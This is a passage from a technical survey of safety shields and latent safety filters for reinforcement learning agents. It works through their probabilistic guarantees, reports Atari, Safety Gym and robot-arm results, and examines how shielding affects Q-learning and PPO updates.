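$\Delta$ is the violation probability that the designer tolerates over the next $T$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is a margin for sampling error. Since 0.99 × 512 = 506.9, at least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe for the action to pass.

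The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to stray from the true probability. If $\mu$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat\mu$ is the share of safe futures among $m$ samples, then

$$\Pr\big[|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the condition in the paper:

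$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than the margin, whereas in earlier sections it was a risk threshold. With 512 samples and a margin of 0.09, $\delta = 2e^{-8.29}$, or about 0.0005. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* gives $\delta$ as roughly 0.1 in a footnote and attributes this to a tighter bound that covers only overestimates of safety. But a tighter bound should give a value smaller than 0.0005. The one-sided form of the inequality, which drops the factor of 2, gives about 0.00025. Under the stated condition, 185 samples would be enough to reach $\delta = 0.1$.

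The later paper suggests where the figure may come from. Goodall and Belardinelli add a theorem for futures sampled from a learned model, which requires four times as many samples:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With the same settings, this gives $\delta \approx 0.25$, and its one-sided form gives 0.13. The footnote's 0.1 is close to the second value, so it may be a rounded result of a similar calculation.

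The test is much stricter than a tolerance of 10% suggests. If an action has a 2% risk under the world model, the shield blocks it about 94% of the time, because more than five of the 512 futures are unsafe. At a 1% risk, the shield still blocks the action about 40% of the time. The earlier paper acknowledges that the margin can make the shield overly conservative and mentions subtracting the margin instead, which would make the shield too permissive.

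### The bound assumes the true dynamics

The first version of the bound requires futures sampled from the real environment. The shield samples from its world model, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only an accurate estimate of the risk *in the model*. If the model predicts that the agent will walk across lava unharmed, all 512 sampled futures will be safe, and drawing more samples won't correct the error.

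The theorem for learned models closes this gap by assuming that the model is nearly correct. Half of the margin covers sampling error, and the other half covers the model's errors, which can add up over the steps. With a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, the model's probability for any event in the next step can be off by at most 0.045 ÷ 30 = 0.0015. This limit must hold in every state, though Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that it may be enough for it to hold in the states relevant to safety. Those states often have the least data, because a successful shield keeps the agent away from them.

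For environments with a countable list of states, they also calculate how much data would achieve this accuracy. The agent must have tried every action that the policy is at all likely to choose in a state at least

$$\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $\alpha = \epsilon/n$ is the allowed model error for $n$ steps. In a grid where a move has only four possible outcomes, 4 can replace $|S|$. With three actions, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.09/30 = 0.003$, the result is about 9.7 million tries of each action in each cell. The agents in their Atari experiments took 10 million steps in total.

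For images, which have no such list of states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the latent state captures everything the history reveals about the true state, the error in predicting true states is no larger than the error in predicting latent ones. Dreamer's training reduces the latent error, which is a good reason to use this kind of model, but doesn't guarantee that it falls below 0.0015. The theorem also doesn't cover a latent state that has lost information about the hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli write that they minimise the distance "in the hope that" the earlier results apply.

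### Atari results from single runs

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* reports the first experiments, in which DreamerV2 is the world model and the agents receive only screen images of the game. Each agent trained for 40 million frames. In Assault, the rule forbids being hit or overheating the gun. In Seaquest, it forbids being hit, running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early.

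| Game | Violations, unshielded | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest, where the best score also fell by 38%. Unlike latent shielding, this method used neither a delayed start nor punishment for overridden actions. Each result comes from one seed, which is too few to separate the shield's effect from luck in training. The best score comes from a single episode, so one lucky game can determine it.

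Goodall and Belardinelli then ran tests on five games with the newer DreamerV3, again with one seed per agent. They added a Lagrangian baseline, an unshielded agent that adjusts a penalty on violations during training.

| Game | Violations, unshielded | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
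| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three agents in every game, from 21% fewer than the unshielded agent in Enduro to 97% fewer in Kung-Fu Master. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest reductions or the fact that violations fell in all five games, but the size of any one effect is uncertain. In Seaquest, the shielded agent had by far the best score, though it had the worse score in the first experiment. In Enduro, two older algorithms without world models or shields, IQN and Rainbow, had fewer violations than the shielded agent (129,012 and 108,000).

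Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that scores improved because following the rules is also good play, since a player who avoids hits survives longer. They acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training, when every component is still untrained.

### Camera images in Safety Gym

When reward and safety conflict, the base policy and the shield can work against each other. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies the method to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. The robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and the agent sees only a 64 × 64 image. If the shortest path crosses a hazard, the base policy keeps steering into it and the safe policy keeps braking, so the robot may never go around it. Returns from the original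 method varied widely.

Their remedy was to give the base policy some information about safety. The simplest of three variants trains the base policy on the return minus a weighted estimate of future cost. The table compares this variant with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3. The values are averages over five seeds with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Return, shielded | Return, Lagrangian | Violations, shielded | Violations, Lagrangian |
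|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 17.3 ± 3.3 | 19.2 ± 0.9 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 24,996 ± 6,627 |
| PointGoal2 | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 15.8 ± 1.8 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 52,157 ± 6,151 |
| CarGoal1 | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 11.2 ± 4.1 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |

This is stronger evidence than the Atari results because the intervals for violations don't overlap in any task, and violations fell by 43% to 63%. Returns were lower on average, and clearly lower in PointGoal2. The shield still allowed nearly 30,000 violations in 1.5 million frames of training, or about one in every 50 frames. In a longer, 10-million-frame run on PointGoal1, the simple variant appeared to become unstable, while the two more elaborate ones did not.

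The 2024 paper also extends the theorem for learned models to continuous states. The model's error, measured by KL divergence, must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. For a margin of $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$ steps, the limit is 0.0000045. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and say it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space.

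### Recovery-based shielding

Approximate model-based shielding estimates what would happen if the base policy stayed in control for the next 30 steps, so it can block actions earlier than necessary. Suppose the agent in the lava room stands at (1, 2), facing east, and the base policy would walk straight into the lava at (3, 2). Every imagined future ends in lava, so the shield rejects the first step, although the agent could still turn away at (2, 2).

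*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) simulates the proposed action followed by the *safe* policy. In the same example, the safe policy would turn at (2, 2), so the shield allows the first step and blocks the second. This is close to the definition of $risk(s,a)$ in the first section, which also assumes careful behaviour after the action, except that a learned safe policy may be worse than the best possible one.

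The new check gives a guarantee for whole episodes. The shield allows an action at step $t$ only if the probability of a later violation under the safe policy is below $\epsilon_t$. If following the safe policy from the start has a total risk of at most $\epsilon$, and the step limits add up to at most $\epsilon$, then the probability of any violation is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the base policy proposes. The proof uses the last proposed action that the shield allowed. After that action, the safe policy is in control, and its risk is below the limit checked at that step. The union bound from the previous section covers the earlier steps.

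The proof requires correct risk estimates. In small environments whose states can be listed, the algorithm can compute the risks exactly or learn them from counts. Most of the experiments in *RECREG* use such environments, with ten seeds, and the agents met the required safety probability in almost all of them. These agents receive the state directly, so the results don't carry over to agents that learn from pixels.

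A separate version uses DreamerV3, learns from images in Seaquest and Safety Gym, and can also enforce rules that depend on the past. One Seaquest rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the latent memory must track the time. Averaged over five seeds, the agents earned higher returns than agents with approximate model-based shielding or a Lagrangian penalty, and had a low violation rate. The other Seaquest rule was a weaker test of the shield because it is so close to good play that unshielded DreamerV3 also rarely broke it.

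The guarantee for whole episodes isn't useful in these image experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli set the limit to 0.01 at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270, far above 1. To keep the total at 0.1, each step would need a limit of about 0.0000037. To establish such a low risk with 95% confidence, the shield would have to sample roughly 800,000 imagined futures without a violation, and the result would hold only for the world model.

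## Reachability filters in latent space and the hazards they miss

The shields in the previous section sample imagined futures at every step and count how many contain a violation. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, does most of the computation before the agent acts. It gives each state a value that measures how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything possible to stay safe. At run time, the filter only has to check the value of the next state.

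### Margin and value

The designer starts with a margin function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere. For a car driving towards a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall. The value then satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum picks the safest action at each step, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the resulting path. If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. The action that achieves the maximum also serves as the fallback action.

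Suppose the car is at distance 2 and speed 3, and braking lowers the speed by one before each move. The car moves 2 units, then 1, then stops, so its distances are 2, 0 and −1. Its value is −1 even though its current margin is 2. A parked car at the same distance can stay where it is, so its value is 2. For any distance $d$ and whole-number speed $v$, full braking gives $V = d - v(v-1)/2$.

A single frame looks the same for a slow car and a fast one, so the filter also needs information about speed. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that if no sensor measures the speed, a learned filter's latent state has to encode it.

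### Learning the value from images

Control theorists traditionally compute $V$ on a grid of states, which requires equations of motion and works only in a few dimensions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the state with the latent state $z$ of a world model. Their latent safety filter can enforce rules that are hard to write as equations, such as not spilling sweets from an open bag. They build and use it as follows:

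1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions, including some failures.
2. A person or a simulator labels the recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to output positive numbers for safe latent states and negative numbers for failed ones.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns the value and a fallback policy inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image.
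4. At run time, the world model predicts the next latent state under the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold $\epsilon$, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses.

Learning the fallback policy causes no new accidents because the agent practices inside the world model. However, Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

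To make the learning converge, they add a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state in the world model. Discounting gives extra weight to the present margin, so a small $\gamma$ can hide a crash. For the car at distance 2 and speed 3, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a value of −0.61, which still has the right sign. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the value is +0.75, and the filter would classify the doomed car as safe.

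### Tests on a simulated car and a robot arm

In the simplest experiment, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to steer around a round obstacle. The exact value is known for this problem, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the image-based filter against it. The filter misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter that learned from the true state. Only 0.3% were unsafe states that it classified as safe. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle, the image-based filter's fallback policy avoided it 240 times and the true-state filter's policy 246 times. The training labels came from the simulator's true state, but the filter didn't need that state after training.

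In another experiment, the world model was trained on data in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. The missing data made this filter too cautious, but missing data about failures could make a filter not cautious enough.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. The base policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained on camera images with a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an older method whose safety critic estimates the risk of a violation. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs with each outcome.

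| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The latent safety filter prevented eight of 18 accidents without stopping any run. A difference of eight runs in 50 could be partly due to chance, but SQRL was clearly sensitive to its threshold. In one recorded sequence, the value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

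The third experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the robot lifting the bag without spilling, and 150 of spills. The base policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one of them on bad demonstrations, and it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

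The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar, but that the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### Why abrupt switching harms the task

A filter of this kind leaves the base policy alone until the last moment and then hands control to a fallback policy that ignores the task. The robot avoids the spill but may never lift the bag. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function $B$ that is positive in safe states, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

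$$B(f(s,a)) \ge \alpha B(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

The safety level may fall at each step, but only by a limited fraction, so it never becomes negative. In theory, the reachability value can serve as $B$.

The car at distance 6 and speed 3 has a value of 3. If it coasts, it will be at distance 3 with the same speed and a value of 0. A switching filter that requires a positive value rejects coasting and brakes fully. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the barrier condition requires a next value of at least 1.5. Lowering the speed by half a unit leads to distance 3.5 and speed 2.5, which has a value of exactly 1.5, so the barrier filter brakes half as hard as the switching filter.

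*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why a latent safety filter's value doesn't work well in this condition. The filter's margin comes from a classifier that outputs nearly the same number for all safe states. Suppose the margin is +1 at any distance of zero or more from the wall and −1 beyond it. Coasting and full braking from distance 6 then both lead to a value of +1, so the filter doesn't slow the car. It detects the danger only when the value drops to −1.

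A theorem limits the steepness of the value to a fixed multiple of the margin's steepness, provided the dynamics don't spread nearby states apart too much. A smooth margin therefore ensures a smooth value. This upper limit doesn't prove that a steep margin must produce a steep value, but the accompanying experiments show that this happens.

LatentCBF remedies this with two changes to training. A gradient penalty makes the margin rise gradually along straight lines between failed and safe latent states, using the same yes-or-no labels as before. The safety critic $Q(z,a)$, which evaluates action $a$ in latent state $z$, now learns from imagined runs split evenly between the fallback policy and a task policy, because at run time it has to evaluate the actions that the base policy proposes. The filter samples thousands of candidate actions and checks them directly with this critic. Checking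 7,600 candidates took about 10 milliseconds, whereas predicting the next latent state for just 50 exhausted the graphics card's memory.

In a simulated car task, the new filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than those of a switching filter with the same smooth margin, and 27% smaller than those of a switching filter with the old margin. Both filters with the smooth margin kept the car safe in all 100 runs, compared with 41 without a filter.

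The robot results are more striking. The arm again had to lift the Skittles bag, in 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The table gives percentages over all 60 trials.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Barrier function without gradient penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Switching prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead and completed no more lifts than it did with the unfiltered policy. LatentCBF completed twice as many. From the position where the base policy always spilled, LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 trials because it steered the gripper towards a safe grasp. From a position that led to a mixture of grasps, it succeeded in only 40%, partly because its corrections moved the robot into situations that the base policy had never seen. Even with no spills in 60 trials,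 the true spill rate could be up to about 5%.

These gains make the filter less general. The filter in the earlier Skittles experiment protected a human operator and two different policies without retraining. LatentCBF trains its critic on a task policy's behaviour and assumes that this policy stays fixed, so it suits a finished policy better than an agent that is still learning.

### Hazards the camera doesn't show

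A latent safety filter can't respond to a hazard that its input doesn't show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax reached 72 °C, but an ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the one with only the ordinary camera lifted it in three.

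Before building a filter, engineers can measure how much an image reveals about safety. Kim and colleagues use the mutual information between the image $X$ and the safety label $Y$,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the image and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0 to 1. They estimate the score by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output.

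For the wax, the score was 0.22 for ordinary images and 0.80 for infrared ones. The classifiers' accuracies, 87% and 97%, differ much less because failures are rare. If 10% of images show a failure, a classifier that labels every image safe is 90% accurate but provides no information. The score is a lower-bound estimate, so a low score can also mean that the information is there in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The wax scores also came from only about four test recordings.

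Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives ordinary images but must also reconstruct the infrared images, which pushes it to learn how actions affect temperature. The trained filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The mutual information stayed low, at 0.15, because training can't add information to the image. The filter had learned that lifting helps but still couldn't determine when it was necessary, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The base policy in this test only held the pan on the hotplate, so lifting too early had no downside.

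In the second task, the image shows a failure only once it is happening. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A world model that used only camera images put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

Here Kim and colleagues adjusted the threshold instead of the model. Their shield checked the predicted probability of failure over the next 16 steps rather than a reachability value, and they used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that would let through about 12% of spills. After this calibration, both the camera-only version and the version with touch spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. But the camera-only version matched the other's safety only by refusing most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, it allowed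 18% of pours, compared with 60% for the version with touch.

### Hazards the encoder drops

The encoder can also discard a visible hazard when it compresses the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call the set of all states that share a latent state a fiber. If an encoder received only one frame of the car and the wall, the state where the car is parked and the state where it is moving fast would lie on the same fiber. A filter that uses only the latent state cannot distinguish them, however well it is trained.

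Encoders rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They compute the overlap, which is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose three cells contain 30, 50 and 20 safe actions, along with one, zero and nine unsafe actions respectively. Only the first and third cells contain both kinds, so the overlap is (30 + 20) ÷ 100 = 50%.

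To refuse every unsafe action in the data, a filter with one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of safe actions. This is because refusing the one unsafe action in the first cell, for example, means refusing the 30 safe ones there too. The overlap also depends on cell size, so it is useful for comparing encoders but not as an absolute measure.

One study compared three filter designs in a maze where a ball must avoid the walls and a block whose position changes. The first uses the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second also trains the world model to predict safety labels. The third adds a separate encoder that learns only from the safety labels. All three filters were conformally calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The table gives percentages.

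| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, all | Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97 | 30 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96 | 32 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 16 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The ordinary encoder had kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter on the separate encoder was correct for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

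The first filter still met its overall target of 2% because most unsafe actions involved walls, and it could use the ball's position and speed to avoid them.

With the separate encoder's filter, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as without any filter, compared with 39% and 32% for the other two designs. The share of episodes ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%.

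The classifier's errors depend on the form in which an encoder presents information, as well as on what information it loses. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, which includes the block's position, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder. The comparison covers one maze, and two of the three encoders come from a single training run.

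Large pretrained encoders don't remove the problem. Tabbara and colleagues built filters on six encoders, five that others had trained on large image or video collections and one from their own world model. When the encoders were left unchanged during filter training, four of the six filters produced more violations in a simulated car task than using no filter. Adapting the encoders while training the filter usually helped. With DINO-CLS, a compact output of the vision model DINOv2, it reduced violations in the car task from 4.96 to 0.60 per episode. In a harder driving task, where the car always reached its goal without a filter, the same change reduced violations from 48.6 to 30.7 but also lowered the success rate from 44% to 26%.

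### Thresholds that follow the filter's errors

Even when the latent state contains all the relevant information, the learned value can be wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training. A fixed threshold can't adjust to these errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, raise the threshold when recent estimates have been too optimistic.

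Their method, ACoFi, compares two numbers after every step. One is the critic's estimate $Q(z_t,a_t)$ from before the action. The other is an updated estimate $R_t$, which uses the value of the latent state that actually followed. The score is $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\, 0\}$, so only errors in the dangerous direction count. The filter keeps a high quantile $q$ of past scores and lets the base policy act only if

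$$Q(z,a) \ge q + \gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the current margin is 1. If recent estimates have been accurate and $q = 0$, the threshold is 0.145. If $q$ rises to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.445, and the filter rejects an action with an estimate of 0.4, which it would have allowed at $q = 0$.

The choice of quantile adapts as well. Adaptive conformal inference starts with a target error rate $\alpha$ and updates a working rate after each step:

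$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - err_t).$$

Here $err_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the working rate adapts. An error lowers the working rate, which raises the quantile and makes the filter more cautious. Over a long run, the share of errors approaches $\alpha$ even if conditions change.

Huriot and colleagues report fewer violations than with a fixed threshold in two simulated navigation tasks, particularly in conditions unlike the training data. They call the guarantee soft. It limits how often the base policy's actions lead to a *learned* value below $\epsilon$, so it doesn't limit real accidents if the learned value is wrong. The limit is also a share of all steps, not just the steps where the base policy acts. With $\alpha$ at 5%, if the filter lets the base policy act on only 10% of steps, half of those steps could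 lead to a learned value below $\epsilon$ without breaking the bound.

### When the imagined future is wrong

ACoFi can miss hazards that were absent from its critic's training, because both of its estimates come from that critic. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The critic had learned from a world model without slippery zones. In their example run, its two estimates agreed for several steps after the car sped up, so the score stayed at zero, the threshold didn't rise and the car crashed.

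UNISafe, an earlier filter, also failed in this run. It trains several predictors and treats a latent state as unsafe when they disagree. All of its predictors had learned from the same data and made the same wrong prediction, so disagreement stayed low throughout the slippery zone.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder produces from the next image, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. In the braking example, suppose the world model predicts distance 4 and speed 3, which has a value of 1. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to 1.5 in distance, the lowest value is −0.5, and the filter brakes.

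In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time. In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the new method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal changed the time step or delayed the images, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method but often stalled, and the new method completed the most runs.

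They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, the new method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. Replayed movements don't react to the filter, so these trials are weak evidence of how a base policy would continue after an intervention.

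The theoretical guarantee is loose at these settings. In the simulated arm task, the prediction error exceeds the radius, with 95% confidence, on at most a fraction $0.3 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. The guarantee does not bound how often accidents happen. It also assumes that runs resemble those used for calibration, and the filter's own interventions can make them differ.

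The method has to observe a prediction error before it can respond, so a car that enters a slippery zone right in front of an obstacle may still crash. It also depends on the encoder to represent the hazard. If the encoder leaves out the block in the maze, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the ball rolls towards the block.

### Can a vision-language model supply the hazard signal?

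All of these filters need labelled failures. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy labelled their Skittles images by hand, but suggest that a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, could label them automatically. A designer could then describe a hazard in words instead of collecting examples of it.

One common type of vision-language model scores how well an image matches each caption in a list and converts the scores into probabilities, so the probability of a hazard depends on the other captions. Suppose an image of the lava room scores 2 for "lava ahead" and 1 for "an empty room". The usual conversion, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, gives lava a probability of 73%. If the designer adds the caption "an orange carpet" and it scores 2.5, the probability of lava falls to 33%, although the image hasn't changed. A filter that blocks the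 agent only when the probability of lava is above 50% would now let it step forward. Tests of this signal should therefore include different sets of captions.

Even a good score for the present image would be only a margin. When the car is at distance 2 and speed 3, the caption "the car has hit the wall" is false, so a correct model would give it a low score. The filter needs a value function or a world model to turn this score into a warning. A hazard score can be highly accurate on single images and still rise only after the last chance to brake, so experimenters also have to record how many steps before each accident the score crosses the threshold.

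Tabbara and colleagues found a similar gap with pretrained encoders: a good failure classifier didn't reliably lead to a good filter. One encoder they tested, R3M, was trained partly by matching videos with language. In a task where a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, a filter that used R3M with a safety critic allowed 1.88 violations per episode, compared with 4.98 without a filter. When the filter instead used a world model to predict the next R3M output, violations rose to 8.14 per episode. R3M's features were useful for judging an action but poor for predicting what would follow. This is only indirect evidence about caption-scoring models, since R3M isn't one.

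A designer can also subtract the hazard score from the reward or use it as the cost in a constraint. This is penalised or constrained training, not a shield. Fewer accidents after such training would not prove that the score predicts accidents, because the agent may have learned to move less or avoid anything orange, even if the score never rises before an accident.

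## How a shield changes what the agent learns

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a shield overrides an action, the record can contain either the action the agent proposed or the one the environment received. This choice affects what the agent learns about hazards and how it will act if the shield is later removed.

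Suppose the agent in the dry lava room stands at (2, 2), faces east and proposes forward, which would take it into the lava. The shield executes a left turn instead, so the agent faces north. The route to the goal runs south to row 4 and through the gap. It takes 11 moves if the agent starts with a right turn and 13 if it starts with a left turn. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the right turn is worth $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, and the left turn $0.9^{12}$, or 0.28. Without a shield, forward is worth 0, because lava ends the episode with no reward.

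### Value-based learning

A value-based algorithm such as deep Q-learning estimates the long-run return of every action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ for the recorded action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) records the proposed action. In the example, the estimate for forward then settles at 0.28, the value of a left turn. This is correct while the shield is on, because choosing forward here does turn the agent left. The agent still prefers the right turn, which is worth 0.35. But if the shield's fallback were a right turn, forward and right would both be worth 0.35, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the safe one. The same tie occurs for every forbidden action when a shield always substitutes the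 best safe action.

If the record contains the executed action, the estimate for the left turn is correct with or without the shield. Q-learning can use this record because its update doesn't depend on who chose the action. However, the agent never gets data about moving forward from this spot. Suppose the network values forward at 0.5 here because it was useful elsewhere. The agent proposes forward, and the shield turns it north. From there, turning back east seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than the 0.31 that the route to the goal is worth. The agent therefore turns back and proposes forward again, and no data ever corrects the 0.5. Control researchers have reported similar oscillations, known as chattering, in policies that ignore their safety filter. Taking the maximum only over the allowed actions $\nabla(s')$ removes the error from the update, and the agent must also choose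 only among allowed actions.

A third option is to record forward with a penalty, such as a reward of −1 and the end of the episode. The estimate for forward drops to −1, and the agent stops proposing it. The algorithm can store the left turn and its real result as a second record. As with latent shielding, though, the agent also learns from the shield's mistakes. For example, if the shield wrongly blocks the gap at (2, 4), the agent learns to avoid it.

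### Policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They make a recorded action more likely if its outcome was better than the average from that state, and less likely if it was worse. This difference from the average is called the action's advantage. Suppose the base policy proposes forward with probability 0.7, right with 0.2 and left with 0.1.

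Recording the proposed action gives the correct update for the shielded environment, because the agent sampled that action from its policy. The average outcome is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.35, or about 0.3. Forward and left are slightly worse than average and right is better, so the policy slowly shifts towards the right turn. If the fallback were a right turn, forward and right would have the same small positive advantage, and the basic update would favour forward because the agent samples it more often. The agent could end up proposing forward almost every time, with the shield replacing it with a right turn.

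Recording the executed action causes a sampling error. With the shield, the agent turns left on 80% of its visits, but the policy gives left a probability of 0.1, so the algorithm counts left eight times as often as it should. Weighting each record of a left turn by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 corrects the count for left, but the agent never moves forward, so there are no records of that action to weight.

In PPO, a wrapper that stores the wrong action's probability can cause a further error. PPO divides the current probability of the recorded action by its probability when the agent acted. Once this ratio is more than about 20% away from 1, PPO ignores updates that would push it further away. If the wrapper records left but keeps the stored probability of forward, the ratio starts at 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14, so PPO learns from left turns that went well and ignores those that went badly.

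An action mask avoids these errors because the agent samples only from allowed actions and the environment executes the sampled action. But training doesn't correct the network's score for the forward action in states where the mask blocks it. When the mask is removed, any preference the network learned in other states affects the agent's choices in these states again.

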